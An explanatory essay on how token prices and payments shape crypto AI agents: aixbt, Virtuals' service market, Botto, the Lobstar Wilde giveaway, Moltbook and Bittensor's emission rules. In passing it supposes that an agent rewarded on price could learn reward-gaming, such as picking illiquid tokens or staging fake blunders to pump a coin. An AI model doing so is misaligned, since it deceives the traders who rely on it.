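A developer known as RXBT launched aixbt in November 2024. The agent follows conversations about crypto on X and posts its views on which tokens matter. Its mission is to supply useful market information, so readers can check whether its posts were useful.

BeInCrypto reported figures from the tracking service Sentient Market showing that 48% of the tokens aixbt promoted rose afterwards and that the average return was 19%. If that average covers all the tokens, the winners must have gained much more than 19%, for example about 50% on average if the losers fell by 10%. But BeInCrypto interprets the 19% as what tokens yield when they do well. If it is the average for the winners alone, a follower who bought every token would have lost money whenever the losers fell by more than 17.5% on average.

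Neither reading shows that aixbt was good at picking tokens. Testing that would require comparing its picks with similar tokens it didn't mention, because many small tokens were rising in late 2024 anyway. aixbt also picks topics that people are already discussing. In *Twitter-Based Attention and the Cross-Section of Cryptocurrency Returns*, Maître, Pugachyov and Weigert counted posts about individual cryptocurrencies from 2018 to 2022 and compared each day's count with a 30-day average. Coins with unusually many posts tended to have higher returns that day and the next. A bot that only named the most discussed coins could therefore have built a respectable short-term record.

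aixbt's posts also affect prices. A separate one-week report, summarised by ChainCatcher, found a real surge after its posts, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million. Most tokens went back to normal trading within hours. The most notable case was a post about the AI token PIPPIN on 9 January 2025. A lasting rise would fit the idea that aixbt had spotted something other traders had missed. A surge that fades in hours looks more like a crowd buying because aixbt had posted, in which case a follower who arrives late may be buying from someone who arrived early.

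This makes the win rate dangerous to reward. aixbt could raise it while giving worse advice, by choosing small tokens with thin liquidity pools, where its own followers can move the price, and by measuring the result soon after posting. No published evidence shows that RXBT tuned the agent this way, but anyone who trained or selected commentators on short-term returns would encourage these choices.

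aixbt has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Holders of its token get access to premium market information, and the agent's creator stands to receive fees when people trade the token. Bold calls attract followers and probably traders, but a careful analyst would often have to post that nothing much happened that day, which attracts neither.

The agent also sells its information privately. According to HOL's *aixbt PROFILE* (2026), a customer can ask it about any crypto project for $1 and get insights "before they become mainstream". Another listing, hosted by QuickNode, offers a ranking of trending tokens for $1 and calls aixbt the top agent for "trading alpha & investment advice" (alpha means above-market returns). The ranking scores tokens on momentum and sentiment, so it partly measures hype.

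Like an ordinary stock newsletter, aixbt can tell a customer that a token is about to become popular, but it can also make the prediction come true with a public post. The customer would profit at the expense of the people who read the post. These listings don't show that paying customers hear about tokens first. Time-stamped records of private answers and public posts would settle the question, as would a rule that aixbt waits before posting about anything it has just sold advice on.

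### Paying agents for work

Virtuals has since built a market where agents earn money by selling services through its Agent Commerce Protocol. A client creates a job, an agent proposes a price, and the client puts the money in escrow, where a program holds it. After the agent delivers the work, the client or a separate evaluator either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. An agent doesn't need its own token to sell services this way.

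In principle this is a much better reward signal than a token price, because the person paying wants the work. Coin Bureau, which earns commission on some of the links in its review, collected these unaudited totals on 7 October 2026 from aGDP.io, the platform's own tracker. The last column is revenue divided by jobs.

| Agent | Completed jobs | Revenue | Revenue per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethy AI (automated transactions) | 1.1 million | $572,800 | $0.52 |
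| Axelrod (trading) | 41,600 | $28,100 | $0.68 |
| Otto AI (market information) | 56,600 | $18,000 | $0.32 |
| All agents | 2.28 million | $4.08 million | $1.79 |

Axelrod's token was once worth about 800 times what the agent has earned from services. One busy day of trading in LUNA would have earned its creator half of what Otto AI's customers have paid in total.

Token trading still seems to bring in more than services. Virtuals began the new system more than 18 months ago, so agents have earned at most about $227,000 a month from services on average. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, the platform generated $529,198 in fees, and the treasury kept $159,883. That is almost exactly the 30% set by the trading rules, which suggests that most of the other $369,000 went to creators. The comparison is rough, because service income may have grown recently and the fee total may include some payments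 for services. But these fees came after agent token prices had collapsed, when the incentive to earn from trading should have been weakest.

Virtuals has tried to change these incentives with subsidies. In February 2026 it announced a Revenue Network that could pay qualifying agents up to $1 million a month, more than four times what customers had been paying on average. The subsidy can help useful agents survive until they find customers, but it also gives operators a reason to fake revenue. An operator could set up a second agent, have it hire the first for $1,000 and approve the work. The operator would get the money back, minus charges, and would profit if the reward exceeded those charges.

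It is not known whether operators have done this. Coin Bureau could find no public figures for repeat customers or for the share of activity that would survive without rewards, and the small payments in the table are consistent with either answer. Ethy AI's million jobs at 52 cents each could be real customers automating small transactions, which is the agent's purpose. They could also include many jobs that someone generated to make the agent look busy. Tracing who funded the clients' wallets, and checking whether those clients kept buying after the rewards stopped, would help show how many of the jobs were real.

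The platform's favourite total, "agentic GDP", is easier to inflate because it counts the value that passes through agents, including some of their trading and some payments between them. If two agents passed the same $100 back and forth in a thousand payments, a measure that counted every payment would rise by $100,000, even though no customer had bought anything.

Virtuals pays for useful work through one programme, but it also continues to reward promotion directly. In 2025 it ran a points scheme that, according to Bankless, people could join by holding tokens or by "yapping", which meant posting about Virtuals. A current scheme, Hyperboost, rewards trading and content for 14 days after a token graduates.

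Even honest payments can reward the wrong work. Axelrod's success rate of about 95% counts completed jobs, including trades that lose money. A client who buys a tip from aixbt will usually have to approve it before knowing whether it was right. Luna's customers are buying publicity, so they will reward it for producing hype. Payment for services ties an agent more closely to what its customers want, and many customers on this marketplace are token traders and promoters.

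### Botto: an artist steered by votes

Botto, an art-making system, has had a token for longer than any of these agents, and its token holders influence it mainly by voting. The German artist Mario Klingemann launched Botto in October 2021 with the software group ElevenYellow. The system generates many images each week, and a program called a taste model narrows them to a few hundred. People who have committed BOTTO tokens vote on these, and the project auctions the winner as a digital collectible. The votes also help train the taste model, which affects the images voters see in later weeks.

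Truth Terminal and ai16z lacked this training channel, in which feedback from holders changes a model's later choices by design. But the feedback consists of opinions about pictures, and voters have to look at the work to form them, whereas traders can raise LUNA's price without ever having seen Luna.

Money can still influence the vote. Voting power depends on tokens, so someone with 5,000 tokens outweighs 49 people with 100 each. Holders also benefit if the art sells well, which gives them a reason to vote for the picture they think a collector will buy over the one they like best. If enough of them do this, the taste model will learn what voters expect to sell. Sales at least provide an outside check, since a collector has to spend real money on a particular work. That check is weaker if the collector also owns BOTTO, because a high auction price is good publicity for the token.

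Training on votes can also narrow the art even if no one has a bad motive. Voters can choose only among images that the taste model has let through. If the model learned early that voters like melancholy faces, it would show them more of them, and voters would have fewer chances to discover that they liked anything else. The designers can counter this by including some images that the model would have rejected.

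Botto's record shows that a token project can stick to its stated purpose through a boom and a crash. Botto kept making and selling art after the market for digital collectibles collapsed in 2022, and in October 2024 Sotheby's sold a group of its works for $351,600. A week of rising token prices doesn't change Botto's task, which is to make another set of pictures for people to judge.

The sales don't show that the voters made the art better. Collectors may be paying for Klingemann's reputation, or for the novelty of a machine artist with thousands of human patrons. No version of Botto ran without voters for comparison. On a smaller scale, researchers could ask judges who don't know the vote results to compare winning images with a random sample of the rejected ones. If the judges preferred the winners from the first year but not those from the fourth, the votes probably stopped tracking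 quality. A preference for the winners in every year would be good evidence for letting token holders vote on the work itself.

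## Lobstar Wilde and Moltbook: prices that rose on spectacle

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of its own memecoin and sent him its entire holding instead. The coin's price crashed, then climbed well past its earlier level as the story spread. A few weeks before, a memecoin called MOLT had risen by more than 7,000% because of the fame of Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents that had no affiliation with the coin. Both coins gained value from publicity, which in Lobstar Wilde's case came from a blunder. Neither event alone shows that an agent changed its behaviour in response to the price.

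### A gift of 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. He gave it an X account, access to trading services and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. On 20 February he announced on X that the bot would document its journey toward becoming a millionaire, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. In his later account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written as pashpashpash, he instead recalls telling the bot to be itself and have fun, and says it "wasn't interested in the money". Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the millionaire goal was a real instruction or just a good line for X.

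Strangers soon created a coin called LOBSTAR, sent the bot about 5% of the supply and arranged for its wallet to receive fees on trades. Truth Terminal had received similar gifts, but Lobstar Wilde could spend what it was given. It began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending the coins to someone begging in its replies, and posting a cutting remark about that person. Pash traces this routine to a book the bot had read, Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, which argues that excess wealth must be squandered. The routine was also good marketing, because the bot was buying its own coin and publicly giving it away.

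Then the session crashed. The bot had made a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every later request that included it. Pash had to start a new session. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and notes in files and adds them to each new prompt, so those survived. But only the old conversation had mentioned that the wallet already held 52 million LOBSTAR. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but the session crashed before that step.

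Pash told the bot to catch up by reading its old transcripts. From them it learned its habit of giving coins to beggars, but not how many tokens it held. An X user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The bot bought roughly $320 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterward, and mistook the entire 52 million tokens for the purchase. At that day's price, $320 would have bought fewer than 70,000 tokens, so comparing the balance with the price would have exposed the mistake.

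### Paper value and sale proceeds

Pash puts the loss at about $450,000, and SolanaFloor values the tokens at $441,000 at the time of the transfer. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350 в токенах* gives a more likely account, that the tokens were worth about $250,000 when the bot sent them and reached $442,000 only after the publicity. ForkLog quotes a post the bot made that day, which also mentions "a quarter million dollars".

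The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. The table follows the same tokens, using SolanaFloor's count of 53 million. The last figure comes from the market capitalisation of $145,761 on *Lobstar Price Today*, a page run by the crypto exchange MEXC.

| Time | Value of the 53 million tokens |
|---|---|
| At the transfer | about $250,000 on paper |
| Within about 15 minutes | about $40,000 in actual proceeds |
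| After the story spread | about $441,000 on paper |
| When SolanaFloor reported the story | almost $550,000 on paper |
| Late August 2026 | about $7,700 on paper |

The sale brought in 16% of the tokens' paper value at the transfer. If the recipient sold them all into one constant-product pool, with no fees and nobody else trading, this ratio reveals how small the pool was:

$$\frac{\text{proceeds}}{\text{paper value}} = \frac{y}{y+s}$$

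Here *y* is the number of tokens in the pool before the sale and *s* is the number sold. With *s* at 53 million, *y* comes to about 10 million, so the seller had about five times as many tokens as the pool. The pool also held SOL worth about $48,000, and the seller could not have taken out more than that however many tokens he had. Selling in small batches wouldn't have helped unless new buyers arrived between them.

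New buyers did arrive, but waiting for them might have gained him less than the table suggests. In the same pool, about $23,000 of purchases would have raised the paper value from $250,000 to $550,000, but selling the tokens at that point would have brought in only about $63,000. This is a model, and the real market may have become deeper as the coin got famous. Still, the headline loss of $450,000 is misleading, because the bot could probably have sold the tokens it gave away for around $40,000 that morning.

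### What a learner would conclude from the mistake

Suppose a program scored each of the bot's actions only by the subsequent change in LOBSTAR's price. The gift's score would depend on when the price was measured. The transfer value of $250,000 implies a market capitalisation of about $4.7 million. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar token price recovers 488% after 52M token mishap* (2026), a short item on a news aggregator, reports that the price first fell by 80%, which would have given the gift a very low score at that point. A 488% recovery from there would put the price 18% above its starting level, which fits Pash's statement that the coin had passed its earlier market capitalisation within an hour. SolanaFloor reports that the market capitalisation reached roughly $13 million within a day.

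A day after the mistake, the coin's price had nearly tripled. The intended transfer was a routine gift of $320, and there is no reason to think that sending the correct amount would have had a similar effect. Using the price as a reward would therefore reinforce the error over the correct transfer.

Learning exactly what had raised the price would be much harder for the program. The rise could have come from the size of the gift, the absurd story about the uncle, or the post in which the bot called it "the hardest I have ever laughed". People may also have bought the token because an OpenAI employee had built the bot, which was three days old and already gaining followers quickly. One episode isn't enough to tell which of these mattered. If the program inferred that large gifts raise the price, it would have nothing left to give. It could invent embarrassing mistakes if it inferred that those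 raise the price, since a convincing fake would presumably attract as many buyers as a real one.

The bot gained mainly through trading fees, since it had just given away all its LOBSTAR. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million in trading within 24 hours. By the end of the weekend the wallet held over $300,000, $250,000 more than Pash had put in. That gain equals about 0.6% of the day's trading, though some of it may have come earlier. If the tokens were really worth about $40,000, extra fees from the mistake would cover the loss once they reached that amount. Pash wrote that the attention created by the loss was bringing the money back.

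By late August, LOBSTAR had lost about 99% of the market capitalisation it reached after the mistake, so the reward didn't last for anyone who held on. A program that judged actions by their results six months later would not have drawn that lesson from the gift. But few memecoin traders wait that long, and a program tuned to please them wouldn't either.

### Paid tasks for strangers

Later that day the bot began paying people about $500 each to do things in public and send proof. It had a man in Washington sit at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, and a woman in Málaga ask a stranger on a beach what she was waiting for. A man in Utah climbed a snowy peak and wrote a letter about the imaginary lake on the other side. According to Pash, the bot disqualified three people who had faked their submissions with AI-generated images or pictures from Google.

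After the price rose, the bot began commissioning small performances, where before it had given money to beggars and mocked them. This is the closest the episode comes to a change in behaviour. The tasks may have been a response to its new fame, but they may equally have come from its latest reading, or from having more money to spend and more volunteers. They also resemble the earlier gifts, because in both cases the bot paid strangers to take part in its act. Pash doesn't report any instruction or reasoning that connected the tasks with LOBSTAR's price.

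The bot was certainly under pressure to promote the coin. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar Wilde agent accumulates $1.1M in wallet, heavily invested in Lobstar token* (2026) reports that holders urged it to concentrate on LOBSTAR alone. The source is weak, and the $1.1 million in its title is hard to reconcile with Pash's figures, but traders made similar demands of Truth Terminal. Lobstar Wilde evidently read its replies, since it chose beggars from them. After the crash, it also relearned its role partly from a timeline full of people asking for money and calling it king. Its audience could therefore influence it through the prompt, as Truth Terminal's did.

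Lobstar Wilde could also make such lessons last by editing the file that described its personality, which OpenClaw put into every new session. According to ITC.ua, the bot joked that the mistake was its best advertising campaign so far. If it had written a similar remark into the file, the remark could have shaped its behaviour for weeks. Comparing successive versions of the file with the price and the replies would give far better evidence of drift than the tasks do.

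### Was it staged?

People on X soon suggested that the episode was a stunt to promote the coin, according to a CoinDesk report that MEXC republished. The suspicion was natural, because Pash's agent collected fees from the excitement and the story seemed almost too good to be true. Pash had also advised other developers to give their agents desires and a sense of fun instead of guardrails, so an expensive mishap suited the character he was trying to create.

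His technical explanation is unusually specific for a cover story. He gives the error message and the character limit, and says a newer version of OpenClaw had apparently fixed the fault. Other developers could check whether the older version failed in this way, but confirming it would show only that the crash was possible, not that it caused the gift. The recipient's quick sale also looks more like a lucky stranger cashing in than an accomplice supporting the price, although an accomplice might have wanted the $40,000 too.

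The transcript of the new session, which OpenClaw saves to disk, would be more informative. It should contain the purchase, the balance check and the transfer, in that order. Pash could in principle have edited it, so wallet records would be a useful second check, especially any showing that people close to him bought LOBSTAR during the crash.

Buyers rewarded the episode whether or not it was genuine. If Pash staged the gift, he was responding to the price incentive by using the bot's apparent incompetence to sell a coin. Otherwise, a memory failure increased demand for the coin without anyone trying to raise its price.

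### Moltbook and the MOLT token

Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit, opened on 27 January 2026. The MOLT token gained 7,000%, which turned $100 into about $7,100 on paper. The site was only five days old when January ended, so buyers had no record of useful work to judge, and the token didn't give them a share of the site.

Most token activity on Moltbook consisted of claiming units of existing tokens. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days and classified 62.8% of them as token operations. Most used a protocol called MBC-20, which outside developers had adapted from a Bitcoin standard. An account claims tokens by posting a short line of code with the token's name and the amount. A separate program reads these posts and credits the account, which can later link a wallet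 and collect the tokens on a blockchain. Other posts contained commands that launched new tokens.

These posts served as ledger entries on a social network rather than as ordinary promotion. Their median length was 78 characters, and only 8.2% received a comment. MOLT was one of the most common token names, but anyone could reuse the name, so Ayan's data don't show that it was the memecoin whose price had soared.

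Promotion is more likely to appear among the 815,779 posts in ordinary language. About 10.6% of those were about cryptocurrency and finance, which includes market commentary as well as advertising. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they connect others in the site's network, and the stated purpose of two of the top twelve was to provide token services. One offered to help agents launch their own coins, and the other let people tip agents in MOLT. So token promoters were prominent on the site, but there is no count of the posts that promoted a token and no measure of whether such posts raised any price.

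It also seems that no one knows how many of the accounts were AI agents acting by themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interaction. Ayan more cautiously points out that Moltbook doesn't verify who runs an account or bar people from taking part. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents register with an API key, a code that lets software use the site, and can choose whether to link a human operator. A key shows that a program can post, but a person may have written the post or told the program exactly what to write.

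Even the number of agents is doubtful. Moltbook's homepage advertised more than 2.8 million, while Ayan found 175,036 in the posts and comments, about one for every 16 advertised. Some of the gap comes from comments that Ayan couldn't collect, and many registered accounts may never have posted. A trader who bought MOLT believing that millions of AI agents had formed a society was relying on a number that is weak evidence of how many were active, let alone autonomous.

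The timing suggests that money may have drawn accounts to the site. After MOLT's January rise, token posts peaked on 9 February, when they made up 96% of all posts. That day, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time, so new accounts produced much of the surge. Operators had probably set up many of them to collect tokens, which is different from an existing agent giving up philosophy to pursue tokens.

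Accounts that posted both token operations and ordinary text mostly moved away from token operations. Ayan compared the first and second halves of activity for 2,436 such accounts, each active for at least a week. In the second half, 59.1% had shifted toward ordinary text and 19.0% toward token operations. Ayan suggests that operators may have given their agents new instructions, perhaps because claiming tokens had become less profitable. If so, a financial incentive did change what the accounts posted, through the people who ran them.

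Ayan has published the posts but didn't compare them with token prices. A researcher could take accounts that existed before a token's price jumped and count how often they claimed or mentioned the token in the following days, using other tokens on the site for comparison. An increase would be evidence that the price had changed what existing accounts did. Without the accounts' prompts, though, the researcher couldn't tell whether the models or their operators had reacted.

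## Bittensor: a network that pays AI projects by token price

Bittensor is a blockchain network that creates a currency called TAO and pays it to competing AI projects. Each project has its own token, and a higher token price brings the project more TAO. The token price is part of a published payment formula, whereas observers can only guess whether LOBSTAR's price influenced Lobstar Wilde.

Bittensor pays teams running AI projects, not single agents. It calls these projects subnets, and there are 128 of them. The press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (BrandingBuzz.Agency, 2026) reports that more than 70 teams attended a conference in Montreal in September 2026. One team announced a training run for an 8-billion-parameter language model, and another said that a laboratory was testing molecules from its drug-discovery project. Token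 prices affect this work mainly by influencing the people who decide what to build and how to spend the money.

### How price becomes income

In each subnet, participants called miners run AI models to do a task, such as generating text, and validators score the results. Miners with higher scores earn more, but the support the whole subnet receives depends on the token price.

Anyone can back a subnet by using TAO to buy its token from a liquidity pool. Bittensor calls this staking. According to *Emissions*, part of Bittensor's official documentation, the software creates up to 7,200 new tokens a day for each subnet's participants. By default, miners get 41%, validators and their backers get 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%.

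The software also creates 3,600 TAO a day for the whole network. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) put the daily value at about $1.2 million. Each subnet's share goes into its pool, along with enough of the subnet's own tokens to keep the price steady. When a limit prevents the software from adding enough tokens, the software uses the leftover TAO to buy the subnet's token.

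An owner can therefore receive up to 1,296 subnet tokens a day, worth about 26 TAO at a price of 0.02 TAO each and about 65 TAO at 0.05. But the owner can sell them only for TAO that is already in the pool. A high price makes the owner's tokens more valuable and also brings TAO into the pool.

Price also determines which subnets survive. According to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* (2026), when the network is full and a new project joins, the software removes the subnet with the lowest moving-average price among those at least four months old. Spore.fun's agents died under a similar rule. Gaspar, a strategist at the crypto firm FalconX, discloses that he will benefit if his report increases interest in Bittensor, which makes his unflattering figures more trustworthy than his optimistic claims.

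Bittensor has repeatedly changed how it divides the TAO:

| Period | What determined a subnet's share |
|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Votes by the 64 largest validators |
| February to November 2025 | Moving average of the token's price |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | Moving average of purchases minus sales ("Taoflow") |
| From June 2026 | Moving-average price, reduced if the subnet withholds miners' rewards |
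| From 27 July 2026 | The same, with a further cut for subnets that score low |

### The case for letting a market decide

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes the original system, in which the 64 largest validators set each subnet's share by voting, with each vote weighted by the TAO behind it. In *Dynamic TAO*, Rao, Dr. Nick and 0xcacti proposed replacing these votes with token prices.

They complained that validators had too many subnets to assess and lost nothing by leaving old votes unchanged. Validators could also earn more by voting for subnets they worked in. A subnet's owner could promise a validator part of the subnet's income in return for votes, which benefited both of them at the expense of better projects.

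Under Dynamic TAO, anyone could raise a subnet's share by buying its token. Rao and colleagues expected prices to combine the knowledge of many more people and to make bribery impractical, since a briber would have to pay off a large crowd for a long time. They also argued that a market could cope with any number of subnets. Another advantage over voting is that a trader who backs a useless subnet can lose money.

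This depends on token prices following the quality of the work. Rao and colleagues write that "there is no correct way" to reflect performance in payments, and they choose to treat the tokens as speculative instruments whose prices correlate with performance. In their mathematical model, each price moves at random around a trend, so the model can't show whether good work raises the price.

Gaspar mentions an argument in the market's favour, that investors who can assess thousands of listed companies should be able to assess 128 subnets. Investors have noticed at least one achievement. Templar, a subnet run by an AI lab called Covenant, trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on a decentralised network. After the news spread, Templar became the third-largest subnet by market capitalisation. Gaspar also thinks Dynamic TAO pushed teams to impress investors by finding paying customers.

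The comparison with listed companies is generous, though, because few people trade most subnet tokens. In the week to 1 May 2026, only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders. In over a third of subnets, the 20 largest holders accounted for most of the trading. About 21% of all TAO was staked in subnets, while half was in a safer option that doesn't back any particular subnet. Many subnets had so few traders that one rich buyer could set the price, without needing to bribe a crowd like the manipulator Rao and colleagues imagined.

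Subnet prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Maymin followed 128 subnet tokens for 406 days and found that the smallest third gained 1.01 percentage points a day more than the largest third, before trading costs. He attributes this to how liquidity pools set prices: a purchase that adds 1% to a pool's TAO raises the token's price by about 2%. Subnets' participants often spend their rewards on more of the same token, so equal rewards would raise small subnets' prices faster, regardless of what the subnets produced.

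Maymin tested this explanation using Bittensor's halving of the amount of new TAO on 14 December 2025. The daily gap between small and large subnets fell from 1.17 to 0.51 points, close to the halving he predicted. But Taoflow was replacing the price rule in the same weeks, so the fall may have had more than one cause. Maymin discloses that he co-owns a project on Bittensor. He didn't measure the quality of any subnet's work, so it's unclear from his results how well prices reflected it.

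### Owners buying their own tokens

The price rule let owners get more TAO by buying their own token. In a constant-product pool, a buyer can double the price by adding TAO equal to 41% of the pool's TAO reserve, since 1.41 squared is about 2. The design in *Dynamic TAO* had no trading fees, so if nobody else traded, the owner could later sell the tokens for what they had cost. In the meantime, the subnet would have received a larger share of new TAO. The owner's main risk was that other holders would sell first.

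ChainCatcher reports that just before Dynamic TAO launched, an anonymous user took over a subnet and turned it into a memecoin called TAO Accumulation Corporation. Tokenomist concludes that subnet 28, apparently the same one, attracted emission because of how its backers positioned their capital, not because of strong AI output.

It is unclear how much TAO went to artificially inflated tokens. Gaspar says that Bittensor abandoned the price rule partly because of concern that established subnets were farming emission, but he gives no amount. Some subnet tokens rose above 0.40 TAO in April 2025, and some of that spring's leading tokens fell by 80 to 90% before the end of the year. Ordinary speculation could have caused these swings without any manipulation by owners, but either way the formula paid more TAO to a subnet with an inflated price.

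### Taoflow: paying for new money

A token's price can also stay high after its backers start to leave. Gaspar cites this as a main reason for Taoflow, because a subnet with a high price could lose money for weeks and still receive a large payment. TAO Times' *Proposed Emissions Changes* describes the alternative that co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, presented in 2025. His proposal was meant to reward subnets that kept attracting TAO and cut payments to idle ones.

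Taoflow took a moving average of the TAO that people staked in each subnet minus the TAO they withdrew. It then divided new TAO among the subnets in proportion to these averages, counting negative ones as zero. According to Taostats' *Tao Flow*, the rule began to take effect in November 2025 and was due to cover all new TAO by December. TAO Daily's *Understanding the New Bittensor Emission Rules* predicted that it would reward steady growth over temporary hype, because the effect of a short burst of buying would soon fade from the average.

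Some teams responded by using their revenue to buy their own tokens. Gaspar names Chutes and Lium, two of the largest subnets, which spent most or all of their revenue this way. That revenue came from customers, so in their case Taoflow rewarded useful work to some extent. But buying tokens raised a team's score immediately, while spending the same money on the product helped only if the improvements later brought in buyers.

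Other teams stopped paying their miners, the people who were supposed to do the AI work. When miners sold the tokens they earned, they took TAO out of the pool, which lowered the subnet's score. A subnet's owner could prevent this by directing the miners' rewards to the owner's account, where the network withheld them. Bittensor users call this burning. According to data that Gaspar cites, 67 of the 128 subnets burned at least 99% of their miners' rewards on 16 April 2026, and only 20 burned none.

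Subnets were burning tokens before Taoflow. TAO Times' *Spotting Subnet Scams*, an earlier issue of the same newsletter, reported 32 subnets that burned everything while the price rule was in force. Burning also supports a token's price, because fewer new tokens reach the market. It doesn't always mean a project is idle, since a team with revenue may burn tokens to offset the new supply. Still, the later count is about twice as high, as one would expect after a rule change that made miners' sales more costly to owners.

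### Moving the same money between subnets

TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes another weakness of Taoflow, a cycle in which the owner of several subnets bought one subnet's token, collected the extra emission, sold the token, and moved the money to the next subnet. By the time the owner came back to the first subnet, its moving average had largely recovered from the sale.

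Suppose an owner has two subnets and 1,000 TAO, and nobody else trades. The effect of a purchase or sale on the average halves every 30 days. Spending the TAO on the first subnet's token gives that subnet a score of 1,000, in arbitrary units, which falls to 500 after 30 days. Selling the token then lowers the score to −500, which counts as zero, and spending the same 1,000 TAO on the second subnet's token gives that subnet a score of 1,000. After another 30 days, the first subnet's score has risen to −250, so buying its token again raises the score to 750.

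| Day | Score if the money stays in the first subnet | Score of the latest subnet if the money moves every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 250 | 750 |
| 90 | 125 | 750 |

After the first purchase, the rotating owner brings no new money to the network but keeps getting a high score. The exploit worked because Taoflow counted every purchase in full but ignored any part of a sale that took the score below zero. The other column shows that even for honest projects, loyal backers counted for less each month. A subnet that had already attracted all the support it needed would still have had to find new buyers.

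Critics name one case, subnet 104. According to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters*, its owner bought small amounts of the subnet's token to raise the price and attract emission. TAO Daily doesn't report how many owners did this or how much TAO they collected.

Around May 2026, Bittensor's developers tried to fix Taoflow by subtracting the support that the network gave each subnet, including automatic token purchases. TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* explains that this support had made some subnets look more popular with investors than they were. In June, the developers dropped flow and went back to price.

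### The June 2026 formula

Under a price rule, the same money can't keep up the price of two tokens at once, so rotating it between subnets gains nothing. But going back to price also brought back the chance to profit from buying one's own token. The developers added a penalty for burning, and Bittensor's *Emission* gives the resulting formula:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{p_i(1-b_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-b_j)}$$

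Here *p* is the moving average of the token's price, and *b* is the fraction of the miners' latest rewards that the network withheld because they were going to the subnet's owner. The sum covers every subnet that is eligible for TAO. (An early version also favoured younger subnets, but the developers removed that part, according to Taostats' *Tao Emission*.)

Suppose three subnets have average token prices of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 TAO, and the network divides 3,600 TAO among them each day. At first, none of them burns any rewards.

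| | Subnet A | Subnet B | Subnet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 20% (720 TAO) | 30% (1,080 TAO) | 50% (1,800 TAO) |
| A's average price doubles to 0.04 | 33.3% (1,200 TAO) | 25% (900 TAO) | 41.7% (1,500 TAO) |
| A also withholds half of its miners' rewards | 20% (720 TAO) | 30% (1,080 TAO) | 50% (1,800 TAO) |

When A's price doubles, A gains 480 TAO a day at the expense of B and C, even if none of the three has changed its work. Withholding half of the miners' rewards cancels the gain.

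The penalty makes burning a poor way to get more TAO. A team that burns half of its miners' rewards needs the token price to double to keep its original weight in the formula. With the default split, the burn removes only about a fifth of the new tokens that participants would otherwise receive, which is unlikely to double the price.

Burning became less common. In April, 67 subnets burned at least 99% of their miners' rewards. On 27 July 2026, 35 of the 128 subnets burned all of them, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* (2026). The two counts use slightly different thresholds. Bittensor's leaders had also started cutting off inactive subnets by then, so the formula may not be the only cause of the decline.

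Paying miners is only a proxy for useful AI work. An owner could set up miners under other names, have them do nothing, and pay them in full. The software would find no withheld rewards because it checks only for accounts linked to the owner. TAO Daily reports that the developers considered it hopeless to measure good mining automatically and left validators to judge it. If validators decide that a subnet is faking its work, they can direct its rewards to the owner's account, which triggers the penalty. The penalty also applies to honest teams that burn tokens to limit the supply.

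### Smoothing the price

Bittensor's main protection against sudden price manipulation is the moving average. Taostats and Maymin say that the average used for Taoflow had a half-life of 30 days, while Gaspar calls it an 87-day average. Both descriptions can refer to the same smoothing. Each day, the new average *A* combines the old average with the latest observation *x*:

$$A_{\text{today}} = (1-a)\,A_{\text{yesterday}} + a\,x_{\text{today}}$$

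An "87-day" average commonly uses *a* = 2/(87 + 1), or about 2.3%. The weight of each past observation then shrinks by 2.3% a day, halving every 30 days, so observations older than 87 days still count.

If the price average adjusted at the same speed, doubling a token's price for one day would raise the average by 2.3%, while keeping it doubled for 30 days would raise the average by 50%. Like a vesting period for executives, smoothing therefore protects against quick pumps but not against someone able to wait.

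The average moves even more slowly for new subnets, whose pools are often small and easy to manipulate. It responds at half the normal speed when a subnet is four weeks old and at three-quarters speed at twelve weeks. The software also treats any price above 1 TAO as 1 TAO, but this cap has little effect because the tokens usually trade below 0.1 TAO.

Smoothing also delays the response to bad news. In April 2026 Covenant announced that it was leaving Bittensor and sold all its tokens in its three subnets, including Templar, whose training run had been good publicity for the market. Prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once. If a token's price falls by 40% and stays there, an average with a 30-day half-life will still be at 80% of its old level a month later. That is a third higher than the actual price, so the formula will overpay the subnet.

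Covenant said it was leaving because Steeves had too much control over the network. Steeves alleged that Covenant wanted to use Templar's success to raise money elsewhere. He then proposed that owners should have to lock up tokens to keep control of their subnets, so that they couldn't suddenly sell everything. Gaspar points out that an owner might still sell the locked tokens privately.

### A cut for low-priced subnets

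The June formula still paid every eligible subnet that had a positive token price and at least some paid miners. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) criticizes the fact that even a subnet nobody used was collecting TAO. This income made the right to run a subnet valuable, so a new team had to pay about 1,300 TAO for that right. Some tokens apparently had value because of the formula's payments to their subnets, which themselves depended on the tokens having value.

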